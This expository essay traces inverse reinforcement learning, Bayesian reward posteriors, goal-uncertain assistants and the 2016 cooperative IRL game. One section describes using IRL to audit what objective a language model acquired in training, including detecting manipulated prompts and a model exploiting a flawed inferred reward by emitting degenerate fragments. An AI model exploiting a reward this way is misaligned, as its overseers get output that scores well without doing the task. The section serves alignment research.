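Choi and Kim proposed in 2011 that the learner should use the single most probable reward instead. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises their objection that the best policy for the mean reward can contradict the observed behaviour. Averaging cannot cause this if every reward in the posterior makes the observed policy optimal, because Ng and Russell's condition for optimality is a list of linear inequalities, and any average of rewards that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them. Under Boltzmann rationality, however, rewards that fit the behaviour badly still have some probability.

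Suppose the two candidates are a reward that puts the orchard ahead by 0.2 and one that puts the clover ahead by 2. After one flight to the orchard, the first has a probability of 0.82. The average still favours the clover, since 0.82 × 0.2 is less than 0.18 × 2, but the most probable reward favours the orchard, as the bee did. A scientist describing the bee would do better to report the most probable reward than the average, and better still to report both candidates. A beekeeper who has to place the hive today should follow the average, because choosing the clover will probably lose only 0.2, while choosing the orchard has an 18% chance of losing 2. A second flight to the orchard would make the average favour the orchard too.

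Averaging also requires a common scale, which is a harder problem. If the biologist's original nectar and home rewards are equally probable, the mean reward is the same for the orchard and the clover. Tripling the home reward makes the mean higher for the clover. A perfectly optimal bee would behave identically under the original and tripled rewards, so no observation could distinguish them, and the machine's choice would depend on whichever scale the prior happened to use. Boltzmann rationality helps a little, because it assumes that a bee makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But tripling α has the same effect on behaviour as tripling the reward, so the observer can learn the scale only if she already knows how reliable the bee is.

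### A confident posterior can be wrong

Suppose now that the bee prefers to feed near home but has never discovered the clover. The biologist's model assumes that the bee knows what is available, so each flight to the orchard multiplies the odds in favour of the nectar reward by e², or about 7.4. After ten flights the odds are roughly 485 million to one. Her posterior is now extremely narrow around the wrong reward. Its width reflects only the uncertainty her model allowed for, and the model excluded the possibility that the bee didn't know about the clover.

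The evidence for Boltzmann rationality as a model of people is mixed. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which it helped machines learn from human demonstrations or predict what people would do. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work showing visible differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. Those models usually assume a constant discount factor, for example, but many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, yet £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30 days. People also often avoid risks that a maximiser of expected reward would accept.

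One response is to build such habits into the behaviour model. In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong one can produce large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrink as the model improves. Another response is to learn the behaviour model from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model and the reward in separate steps, and had significant practical difficulties.

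In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered learning a reward and a behaviour model together from a single record of behaviour. A bee that loves nectar and is good at getting it behaves exactly like a bee that hates nectar and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, because it adds little more than a minus sign to the reward and another to the behaviour model. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that looks for the simplest combination of reward and behaviour model will always have degenerate solutions available.

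Bayes' rule never changes the relative odds of two explanations that predict the same behaviour. A machine that gave the nectar-loving and nectar-hating bees equal probability would still do so after observing a million flights. The two rewards are exact opposites, so their mean is zero, and the machine would have no basis for helping the bee. A posterior is therefore useful only if the observer has ruled out explanations like the nectar-hating bee, or made them improbable, before seeing any data.

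Skalse and Abate had already identified the discount factor and the model of the environment as weak points, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that even a slight mistake in either can make the inferred reward very wrong. Ramachandran and Amir had ended their paper by asking how well an inferred reward would work if the learner's environment behaved differently from the expert's. Being able to reuse a reward in a different environment was supposed to be a main advantage of learning rewards.

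### Checking posteriors in larger problems

For years Bayesian IRL remained confined to small problems, because methods such as PolicyWalk have to keep working out optimal policies for new rewards. Researchers have since found that it is easier to work in the opposite direction. If the optimal Q-values are known, the reward follows in one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

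*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents ValueWalk, which samples Q-values and derives the rewards from them. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues removed the need for sampling to estimate the posterior with QVIRL, which trains a neural network to output an approximate probability distribution over Q-values.

They tested whether the methods' uncertainty was accurate. On 100 random 64-cell grids, they gave the methods five short demonstrations by a simulated expert. If a method's uncertainty is accurate, the true reward of a cell should fall within its 90 per cent interval about 90 per cent of the time. It did so 89 per cent of the time for ValueWalk, 90 per cent for QVIRL, and only 52 per cent for AVRIL, a faster method that Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021. AVRIL keeps a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes its reward intervals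 much too narrow. The simulated expert followed the behaviour model that the methods assumed, so a good result is evidence that the calculation is accurate, but not that the model fits people.

The same grids allowed a comparison between acting on the mean reward and acting cautiously. The cautious policy maximises the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior, and the mean-reward theorem does not apply to that goal. Returns are on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100 under the true reward. With ValueWalk's posterior, caution raised the average over the worst tenth by about 2 points and lowered the overall average by about 4, both close to the margin of error. Under the true reward, the two policies scored almost the same, 75.4 for the mean-reward policy and 75.8 for the cautious one. The truly optimal policy averaged only 64 over the posterior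 and −4 over the worst tenth. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, so a policy that crosses the others looks risky to anyone who has seen only the demonstrations.

QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, from raw screen images, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. With 20 demonstrations it scored 19.7 and 701, against 20.0 and 740 for a leading method that does not track uncertainty. In other tests it used its posterior to choose which further demonstrations to request, and it learned faster than when it requested them at random.

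Bajgar and colleagues present Bayesian IRL as a way to put into practice three principles that Russell proposed in 2019: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Ramachandran and Amir did not give this reason in their 2007 paper, though they would have been familiar with most of the mathematics that Bajgar and colleagues use.

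### Inferring what a language model optimises

In most work on IRL, a machine observes a person, but *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies IRL to language models. Developers shape these models by training them on feedback, and it is hard to know what objective a model has acquired. Bou and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to infer that objective from the model's answers and to measure how far to trust the inference.

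They first trained language models to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave the trained model and the original model the same prompts and treated each pair of answers as a choice, with the trained model's answer preferred. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model itself computes from the text. The probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in their rewards:

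P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × difference))

For a choice between two options, this is the same formula as Boltzmann rationality, and a difference of 2 gives the biologist's 0.88. For the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters, the inferred reward picked the trained model's answer in 77 per cent of pairs, compared with 75 per cent for a model with about 1 billion. On a second task, where the objective was to be helpful, the figure was 73 per cent for both models.

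The width of the posterior is itself useful for auditing. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether an auditor could identify the affected answers. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a random affected answer above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58 and the mean reward about 0.7. The variance of the reward across the posterior did best, scoring between 0.86 and 0.88.

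Bou and colleagues also fed the data to the method in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. This produced a much narrower posterior than a single round did, which they interpret as a reduction in ambiguity. But accuracy did not improve, at 75.2 per cent with five rounds and 76.0 with one. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. So if both versions used the same data, the extra narrowness must come from the approximation and may be overconfidence.

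Finally, they used the mean of the posterior as the reward for training the original model. When they used the mean from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the means from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as with the real classifier. The mean-reward theorem doesn't rule out the first outcome, because it guarantees the smallest expected loss only if the posterior is right, and training pushed the model towards strange outputs that the first posterior was wrong about.

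Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour. They had chosen the true objective themselves, so they could check their answer against it. An auditor of a commercial model would not have a known objective to check against, and would have to rely on the behaviour model being right.

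## Assistants that were unsure of their user's goal before 2016

Ramachandran and Amir's apprentice could act on a single average reward because it had nothing more to learn about the expert. A machine that can still learn may have to behave differently. Suppose a software assistant could delete a folder of old drafts. It assigns probability 0.6 to the user wanting them gone, which would make deleting them worth +10, and 0.4 to her still needing them, which would make deleting them worth −10. Leaving them alone is worth 0, and asking her first subtracts 1 from the result.

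Deleting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Asking first: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

An assistant that was certain deletion was worth 2 would go ahead, but the uncertain assistant should ask first, even though its average estimate of that value is also 2.

If *p* is the probability that the user wants the drafts gone, deleting them is worth 20*p* − 10 and asking is worth 10*p* − 1. The assistant should therefore leave the drafts alone when *p* is below 0.1, delete them when it is above 0.9, and ask in between. If the user sometimes misreads the question and answers correctly only with probability *r*, asking at the original odds is worth 10*r* − 5, which beats deleting at once only if *r* is above 0.7. The assistant could also wait. If the user is about to open the folder anyway, and what she does there will settle the matter, waiting is worth 5.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the delay.

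Before 2016, several research groups designed machines that weigh choices like these. The researchers mostly wanted to make software less annoying or robots easier to steer.

### Help that interrupts

In 1998 Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft described Lumière, which used a Bayesian model of a spreadsheet user's actions and background to estimate whether the user needed help. The following year Horvitz described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put appointments in the calendar. It estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something and compared the expected utilities of acting, asking the user and doing nothing. This comparison produces two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked the user between the two, and acted above the higher one.

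The penalties in such a program mostly represent small annoyances, but they determine when it should interrupt the user. If interrupting a busy user carries a penalty of 4 instead of 1, asking about the drafts is worth only 2, no better than deleting them at once.

### Asking about a whole utility function

LookOut had to work out whether a user wanted one particular thing. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Craig Boutilier of the University of Toronto treated the user's whole utility function as unknown. He had in mind software that recommends products or helps with medical decisions, where people have different preferences and find them hard to quantify.

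The hidden state of his POMDP is a list of utilities between 0 and 1, one for each possible outcome. The system can ask a question *q*, at a cost c(q), or make a decision *d*, which ends the process. If P is its belief about the utilities, the best it can do is worth

V(P) = max { EU(d, P), −c(q) + γE[V(P after the answer)] }

where the maximum runs over all decisions and all questions, and EU(d, P) is the expected utility of a decision. A typical question is whether the user would prefer a certain outcome to a gamble between the best and the worst. The answers can be wrong some of the time.

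Boutilier noted that the expected utility of a decision depends only on the average of the possible utility functions. This is a one-decision version of a theorem that Ramachandran and Amir published five years later. In Boutilier's model, the rest of the system's belief about the utility function matters because the system can ask questions.

Earlier work had chosen each question by its immediate value, as if it were the last. Boutilier gave an example where this fails. Six outcomes are arranged in a circle. A user likes two neighbouring ones, and the system considers all six neighbouring pairs equally likely. She values the two she likes at about 0.95 and the others at about 0.05. Each pair has a decision that produces one of its two outcomes at random. A safe alternative is worth about 0.75.

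With one question, the system can learn whether she likes the sixth outcome. If she does, two pairs remain, and the better decision is right for one of them and half right for the other. That decision is worth about 0.73 on average, less than the 0.75 from the safe alternative. No single question can change the decision, so a system that looks only one question ahead asks nothing and takes the safe alternative. But with two or three questions, it can identify the pair and make a decision worth about 0.95, which is still well above 0.75 after subtracting 0.02 for each question.

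Boutilier solved such problems approximately. One had 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, and another, about bidding in four simultaneous auctions, had 16 outcomes and 81 decisions. The results were preliminary, and he reported that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because its estimates of the questions' value were too rough.

Boutilier also suggested a version in which the system maximises its own profit and learns the user's preferences to predict what she will buy. The system could hold the same beliefs about her and ask the same questions, but it would know its own objective and be uncertain about hers only as an observer. A user might respond by hiding her preferences. Boutilier mentioned this game as a possible extension, but in the model he built, the user simply answers the questions.

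Boutilier later worked with Jennifer Boger and others on *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005), which describes a system that prompts people through washing their hands. Professional caregivers judged its policies useful. The system's goal was always clean hands. According to Fern and colleagues, the only hidden variable was how responsive the person was to prompts.

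### A goal hidden in the state

Alan Fern, Sriraam Natarajan, Kshitij Judah and Prasad Tadepalli, at Oregon State University, wanted a general theory of assistance to replace separate designs for each application. They presented their model at a workshop in 2006 and a conference in 2007, and published an extended version in 2014. The model eventually got the name "hidden-goal MDP".

The user picks a hidden goal *g* from a known list, then takes turns with the assistant, which tries to maximise her total reward. On each of its turns, the assistant can help or do nothing and watch. After each of her actions, it updates its belief, P(g), by Bayes' rule. Its model of her behaviour starts from the Boltzmann formula and adjusts to her habits, such as always taking the same one of two equally short routes.

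Ramachandran and Amir presented Bayesian IRL at the 2007 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where Fern and colleagues also presented their assistant. Both papers used the same formula for behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir's apprentice finished learning before it acted, while the assistant kept learning as it helped.

The assistant usually cannot solve its POMDP exactly in the time between two mouse clicks. Fern and colleagues therefore gave it a simpler rule. For each goal, it works out Q_g(s, a), the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then helping as well as possible with that goal. It scores the action by the average over its belief:

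H(s, a) = Σ P(g) × Q_g(s, a)

The rule assumes that the assistant will know the goal by its next turn, whatever it does now. For the drafts, deleting scores 2, asking 5 and waiting 6. Waiting is best if the user's next action will reveal her goal with no downside. But if she reveals nothing, an assistant following the rule could wait forever.

Fern and colleagues expected people's actions to reveal their goals quickly in most applications. They noted that the assistant could handle questions by looking a few steps ahead, but their experiments did not include questions. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) added that people and computers often lack a common language for discussing goals, which is another reason for caution about questions. An assistant can avoid this problem by helping with the most likely goal or by taking a step that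 is useful for many goals.

### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested their assistants on 12 computer science graduate students. In the first game, the student walked through a seven-by-seven grid to collect something, such as wood, food or gold. Each cell had four doors, which closed again after one step. The student had to use an action to open a door, but the assistant could open one between the student's moves without using any of the student's actions.

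In their 2006 workshop paper, Fern and colleagues explain that they assigned the students' goals because people in earlier informal trials had changed their minds halfway through, which the model does not allow for. They hid each goal from the assistant.

They tried two versions of the rule. The first calculated the value of helping from the assistant's original model of the user. The second used the updated model and simulated how the user would continue. The first saved 51 per cent of the student's actions on average, and the second saved 55 per cent. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78 per cent, because the student always had to open the first door. These savings are relative to the fewest actions an unaided player would need, so they probably understate the benefit to someone who wanders. Some students stuck to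 one route regardless of which doors opened, while others went through whichever doors were open.

In the second game, the student cooked one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat, but it could not pour ingredients into the bowl, because that was irreversible. Fetching a wrong ingredient did some harm, unlike opening a wrong door, because the student had to put it back. The version of the assistant with simulation saved 64 per cent of actions. The other saved 54 per cent and tended to do nothing until one recipe was much more likely than the rest. In the 2006 version of the game, which had seven recipes, the assistant saved only about 40 per cent. Many recipes shared ingredients, so the student's first moves did not show which one they were following, and the assistant often waited rather than fetch something the student might have to return.

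To find out what the simple rule was missing, Fern and colleagues let the assistant search several steps ahead with simulated users. In the door game, this raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, it made no significant difference. The extra search might help less with real people, because the assistant planned with the same model that generated the simulated users' actions.

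The third test came from office work. An existing program, the folder predictor, suggested three folders whenever someone opened or saved a file, but it did not revise its suggestions. Fern and colleagues treated the destination folder as the hidden goal, so a user who ignored the suggestions and clicked elsewhere gave the assistant new evidence. They used 810 real requests in a hierarchy of 226 folders, with a simulated user who took any useful shortcut. Ordinary Windows needed an average of 2.6 clicks, the existing program 1.37, and the new assistant 1.23. Revising the suggestions alone reduced the average only to 1.34, and the rest of the gain came from also considering folders the user had never opened.

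### How hard it is to help

Fern and colleagues proved that, in a hidden-goal MDP, deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This is true even though the only hidden thing never changes, which makes hidden-goal MDPs look easier than POMDPs in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof holds even when every action has a predictable effect, because the user's own choices can still be random.

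The proof turns a logical puzzle into an assistant's task. Consider the claim that for every *x* there is a *y* that makes both of these statements true:

(x or y) and (not x or not y)

The user secretly picks one of the two statements as her goal. She sets *x* to true or false by tossing a coin, and the assistant then sets *y*. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if her statement is true, which it can always achieve in this example by setting *y* to the opposite of *x*. In longer puzzles, the two take turns setting many variables. The assistant can guarantee a reward of 1 exactly when the logical claim is true, so a fast method for finding the best assistant would also settle all such claims quickly.

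Nothing this user does reveals her goal before the task is over. Fern and colleagues called such cases "quite pathological" and looked for a more realistic class, the helper-action MDP. Here the user is competent on her own, accepts any suggestion that suits her goal, and can ignore the others without penalty. Finding the best assistant is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but an assistant does well if it simply suggests the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their original probabilities.

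Each time the user rejects a suggestion and does something else, the total probability of the goals that remain possible falls by at least half. If the suggestion suited at least half of the probability, rejecting it rules that half out. If it suited less than half, so did the action the user took instead, because the assistant always suggests the action most likely to suit the user's goal. With 226 equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore make at most seven wrong suggestions in one task, however long the task lasts. If the goals are not equally likely, the expected number of wrong suggestions is at most the entropy of the probabilities, measured in bits. The assistant never has to ask the user anything, because each rejection narrows down the goals as an answer would.

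That depends on users being able to ignore bad suggestions without being worse off. Fern and Tadepalli thought this was true of many programs, including what they called "Microsoft's infamous Paperclip", the animated helper in Office, though many of its users would probably have disagreed.

### Questions and joysticks from inside IRL

Work on IRL also produced machines that asked questions and helped people. In 2009 Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and Luis Montesano let a learner choose which demonstrations it received. The learner used a Bayesian posterior over rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir had, to find the state where it was most uncertain about the right action, then asked the demonstrator what to do there. They aimed to estimate the reward as accurately as other methods did, but with fewer demonstrations.

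A learner that asks questions to reduce its uncertainty may ask the wrong ones. Suppose it is evenly divided about whether to turn left or right at one junction, where a mistake lowers the reward by 0.1. At another junction it is 90 per cent sure, but a mistake lowers the reward by 50. Guessing loses 0.05 on average at the first junction and 5 at the second, so an assistant trying to get a good outcome should ask about the second, even though it is less uncertain there. The 2009 learner had no reason to choose questions this way, because it was trying to learn the reward and was not yet acting on it. Active IRL therefore gave learners a way to choose questions without comparing the value of asking with the value of helping.

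Shared control of robots came closer. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick often has to make many small corrections to grasp a cup. The robot can grasp it easily once it has identified which cup the person wants. A common approach was for the robot to predict the most likely target and, once its confidence in that prediction was high enough, blend its own movement with the user's.

In 2015, Shervin Javdani, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Andrew Bagnell instead treated the target as the hidden part of a POMDP. They inferred it from the user's joystick input with the maximum entropy method that Bagnell had helped develop for taxi routes. The robot chose movements by their average value over the possible targets. If two cups stood close together, it could start moving towards both before it knew which the user wanted. Like Fern and colleagues, they avoided solving the full POMDP by assuming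 that the uncertainty would disappear after the next step, so the robot never moved just to find out what the user wanted.

In a user study, people finished faster and with less effort at the joystick when the robot helped while still unsure of their goal than when it used the predict-and-blend method. But their opinions were mixed, and some disliked giving up control. The robot was unsure which object they wanted, but it had no way to represent how much they cared about doing the job themselves.

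### How narrow a list of goals is

One objection to counting this work as an early form of assistance games is that picking a goal from a known list is a much smaller problem than working out an unknown reward. The joystick users' complaint illustrates this objection. In the door game, the assistant knows that the student wants one of a few objects and that each door takes an action. It only has to find out which object she wants, not how she trades one thing off against another. Learning those trade-offs was the whole difficulty with Russell's bees and drivers.

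Fern and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how an assistant could learn the list of possible goals, since goals are not visible as actions are. If the list is incomplete, the assistant can also become confident in the wrong goal, because it divides all its belief among the goals listed. A list of destinations also avoids most reward ambiguity, since walking towards the gold is evidence that the wood is not the goal.

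The definition is broader than the experiments. In a hidden-goal MDP, the reward can depend on the goal in any way, so a "goal" could be a complete set of reward weights. With ten features and ten possible values for each weight, there would be ten billion possible goals. If the user behaved as the helper-action model requires, the assistant would still make at most 33 wrong suggestions, by the halving argument. The difficulty would be computational, because the assistant's rule requires solving a separate planning problem for every goal. Some goals would also lead to the same behaviour and remain tied, but this matters only if they call for different help.

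Boutilier's 2002 system held a belief over every possible utility function for a fixed set of outcomes, rather than over a list of goals. But it made only one decision, and the user did nothing except answer questions. Fern and colleagues handled long tasks in which the user also acted, but tested only short lists of goals. Both approaches existed by 2007, but combining them would have made an already hard calculation much harder.

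### Who got there, and why

| Work | Serves the user's objective? | Can learn while acting? | Treats the user as a strategic partner? | Builds on IRL? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horvitz's LookOut | Yes | It can ask before acting | No | No |
| *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* | Yes | It asks first, then decides once | No | No |
| Fern and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from the user's actions | No | No |
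| Active IRL | It estimates the demonstrator's reward | It asks before acting | No | Yes |
| Shared control | Yes | Yes, from the joystick | No | Yes |

Objective uncertainty, as defined earlier, was in use well before 2016. The payoff of Boutilier's system depended on utilities it did not know, and learning more about them could change its decision. The same was true of the assistant that opened doors. These researchers had ordinary reasons for thinking a helper should allow for being wrong about what someone wants, and they did not need a theory of dangerous machines to see this. Fern and colleagues mentioned helping people with dementia and helping office workers organise their tasks, and the US defence research agency DARPA funded their work.

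This is good evidence that practical aims could lead to the idea, but weaker evidence that IRL would have led there. Fern and colleagues' 2006 and 2007 papers cite no work on IRL, and neither does Fern and Tadepalli's 2010 paper. They did know of Ng, who had worked on IRL, since the 2007 paper cites him for a planning method. The closest reference in the 2014 version is a thesis on inverse optimal control, which appears in a list of work on learning from demonstration. Fern and colleagues distinguished that field from their own by comparing an assistant to a secretary, who learns the boss's habits to help the boss, not to take over the boss's job.

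Boutilier did not cite IRL either, but his 13 references to other people's work include Keeney and Raiffa's textbook and the 1995 POMDP paper by Parr and Russell, both of which Russell had cited in 1998. He was also extending a method that Parr had helped to develop. The discoveries were therefore not fully independent. Much of the work came from researchers who were trained in decision theory and POMDPs and had read some of the same papers.

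Shared control is the best evidence that IRL was an independent source of uncertainty about objectives. Bagnell had worked on IRL for about a decade when he, Javdani and Srinivasa used one of its methods in a machine that helps a person while still unsure of the person's goal. They wanted to make robots easier to operate, and they did this a year before the assistance game. But hidden-goal assistants already existed, so their work does not show that IRL researchers would have thought of the design without those earlier examples.

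In all five cases, the assistant models the user as part of its environment. Fern and colleagues assumed a user who is "oblivious" to the assistant and does not try to teach it. They knew of a more general framework, interactive POMDPs, in which each agent reasons about the other's beliefs, but chose the simpler model because it was easier to solve. Fern and Tadepalli conceded in 2010 that ignoring the user's awareness of the assistant might be unrealistic, and listed active collaboration between user and assistant as an open problem.

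## The assistance game of 2016: what it took from inverse reinforcement learning and what it added

Fern and Tadepalli had left open how a user and an assistant could work together when each is aware of the other. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model that treats the person as a second player instead of as part of the assistant's environment. The three colleagues had already worked on parts of it. Russell had posed the problem of IRL, Pieter Abbeel had developed apprenticeship learning, and Anca Dragan had studied how a robot can move so that people can tell what it intends to do.

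### The rules of the game

An assistance game is like an MDP with two players, a human and a robot, and a reward function that depends on a parameter θ. It proceeds as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ, with probabilities that both players know. Only the human sees θ.
2. Both players see the current state, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's. Each sees what the other did.
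4. Chance picks the next state, with probabilities that depend on the present state and both actions. The players return to step 2, and θ stays the same.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over the possible values of θ.

The robot cannot observe its reward. Its policy may depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so it cannot make tea and check the reward to find out whether the human wanted coffee. It has to learn about θ mainly from what the human does.

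If the robot makes the wrong drink, both players lose the same amount. This gives the human a reason to make her preference clear and the robot a reason to look for signs of it, even though neither gets a separate reward for teaching or learning.

### Why not just use IRL?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two objections to a robot that infers a person's reward function and maximises it. The first, described earlier, was that such a robot would try to get coffee for itself, a flaw they considered obvious and easy to fix.

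They found the second flaw harder to fix. IRL assumes that the demonstrator does the task efficiently, as if no learner were watching, an assumption they called "demonstration by expert". Someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot teaches it little. It would be better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and tell it what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. The robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup itself, even if the result is undrinkable. Standard IRL allows none of this, because the demonstrator only does the task while the learner watches.

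### Why the robot's belief is enough

Finding the best pair of policies looks very hard. In a general cooperative game with private information, each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen. Solving such games is NEXP-complete, and general methods can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

Assistance games are easier because the players see the same states and actions. The human's only private information is θ, which she learns at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore use a method that Nayyar and colleagues had published in 2013. In this method, an imaginary coordinator sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "take out a mug if you want coffee, and the teapot if you want tea". The human applies the rule to her θ, and the coordinator sees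 which action she takes. If she takes out the teapot, the coordinator can rule out coffee.

The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. However long the game lasts, the number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. The robot has seen everything the coordinator has, so it can compute the same belief about θ. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief. The human's action depends on the state, θ and the robot's belief, because teaching the robot well requires taking account of what it already believes.

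The reduced problem can still be very large. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules for the human at every step. The coordinator is also imaginary, so the solution works only if both players have agreed on all the rules before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan, and they deferred the question of how two independent players might arrive at matching policies.

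### Paperclips and staples

To compare their game with IRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described apprenticeship learning as an assistance game with two phases. The robot can learn from the human in the first phase and acts alone in the second. If the human behaves like an expert working alone, as classic IRL assumes, the robot's best response is to use IRL to form a posterior over θ and then maximise the mean reward. The researchers then asked whether the human should behave that way.

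Their example is a workshop that makes paperclips and staples. The reward is

θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples)

where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. In the paper's notation, with paperclips first, the robot's options are (0, 90), (50, 50) and (90, 0).

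The robot gets no more evidence after the human's turn, so by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem it can act as if θ equalled its posterior mean, *m*. Its options are then worth 90(1 − *m*), 50 and 90*m*. It should make 90 staples if *m* is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if *m* is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is higher. If she makes two staples, the robot's posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. On average, 90 staples are then worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15.

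An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, because two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her and one of each is worth 1. She would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, so she would not divide the range into thirds. A robot that expects this behaviour makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, and 50 of each after seeing one of each.

The human can use this. If she makes two staples, the total reward is 2(1 − θ) from her own work and 90(1 − θ) from the robot's, or 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, the total is 1 + 50 = 51. One of each is therefore better when

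92(1 − θ) < 51

which means that θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, or about 0.554. When θ is 0.49, for example, making one of each loses the human 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot then produces 50 instead of 45.9.

These policies are also an equilibrium. If the robot learns that the human makes one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, its mean estimate of θ after seeing that action is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an expert's demonstration is not always the best response to a robot that expects one.

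In this example, however, teaching changes the human's choice for only about 11 per cent of the values of θ and raises the average total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" predicts that experienced users will give demonstrations that help a robot learn, whatever its designers assumed. It cites the accidents with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine as a case where wrong assumptions about users exposed bugs. The workshop robot concludes from one of each item that θ is exactly 0.5 when it might be 0.45, but this mistake doesn't change what it makes, which is 50 of each in either case.

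### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested how much teaching could help in a larger problem. In the first half of each game, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and had to collect as much reward as possible alone. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 known features, each centred on a point in the grid. The robot inferred the list of weights, θ, with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues.

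In one condition, the human maximised reward during the demonstration. In the other, she followed the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward she collects along her path. In the second, φ(τ) lists the features of that path, and φ_θ lists the feature totals the robot would expect from someone with her θ. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to bring φ(τ) closer to φ_θ. In one illustrated case with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive path visited both areas.

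The researchers tested both kinds of demonstration with 500 random rewards. They measured the robot's regret, meaning how much reward it lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. With 3 features, the average regret was 11.3 after an expert demonstration and 0.2 after an instructive one. With 10 features, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3. The error in the inferred reward fell only from 15.3 to 13.3 in the 10-feature case, so the robot could do much better without a much more accurate estimate.

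The regret figures come from the table in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 preprint. The final conference version replaces the table with bar charts and adds a statistical analysis, in which the instructive demonstrations were significantly better on all three measures. The preprint describes the gap as especially large with 10 features, but the difference in regret in its table is 11.8 with 10 features and 11.1 with 3. The final version omits that claim and reports that on the other two measures, which compare the inferred reward with the true one, the gap was larger with 3 features, probably because a smaller set of weights is easier to teach.

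The final version also adds an experiment on how rational the robot should expect the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection cannot tell apart the many rewards that share the same best path.

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, so real users might gain less than it did.

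### Where the ingredients came from

| Ingredient | Earlier sources | In IRL before 2016? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown reward | Russell's 1998 proposal; Ng and Russell | Yes |
| Posterior over rewards | Chajewska and colleagues, for utility functions; Ramachandran and Amir, for MDPs | Yes |
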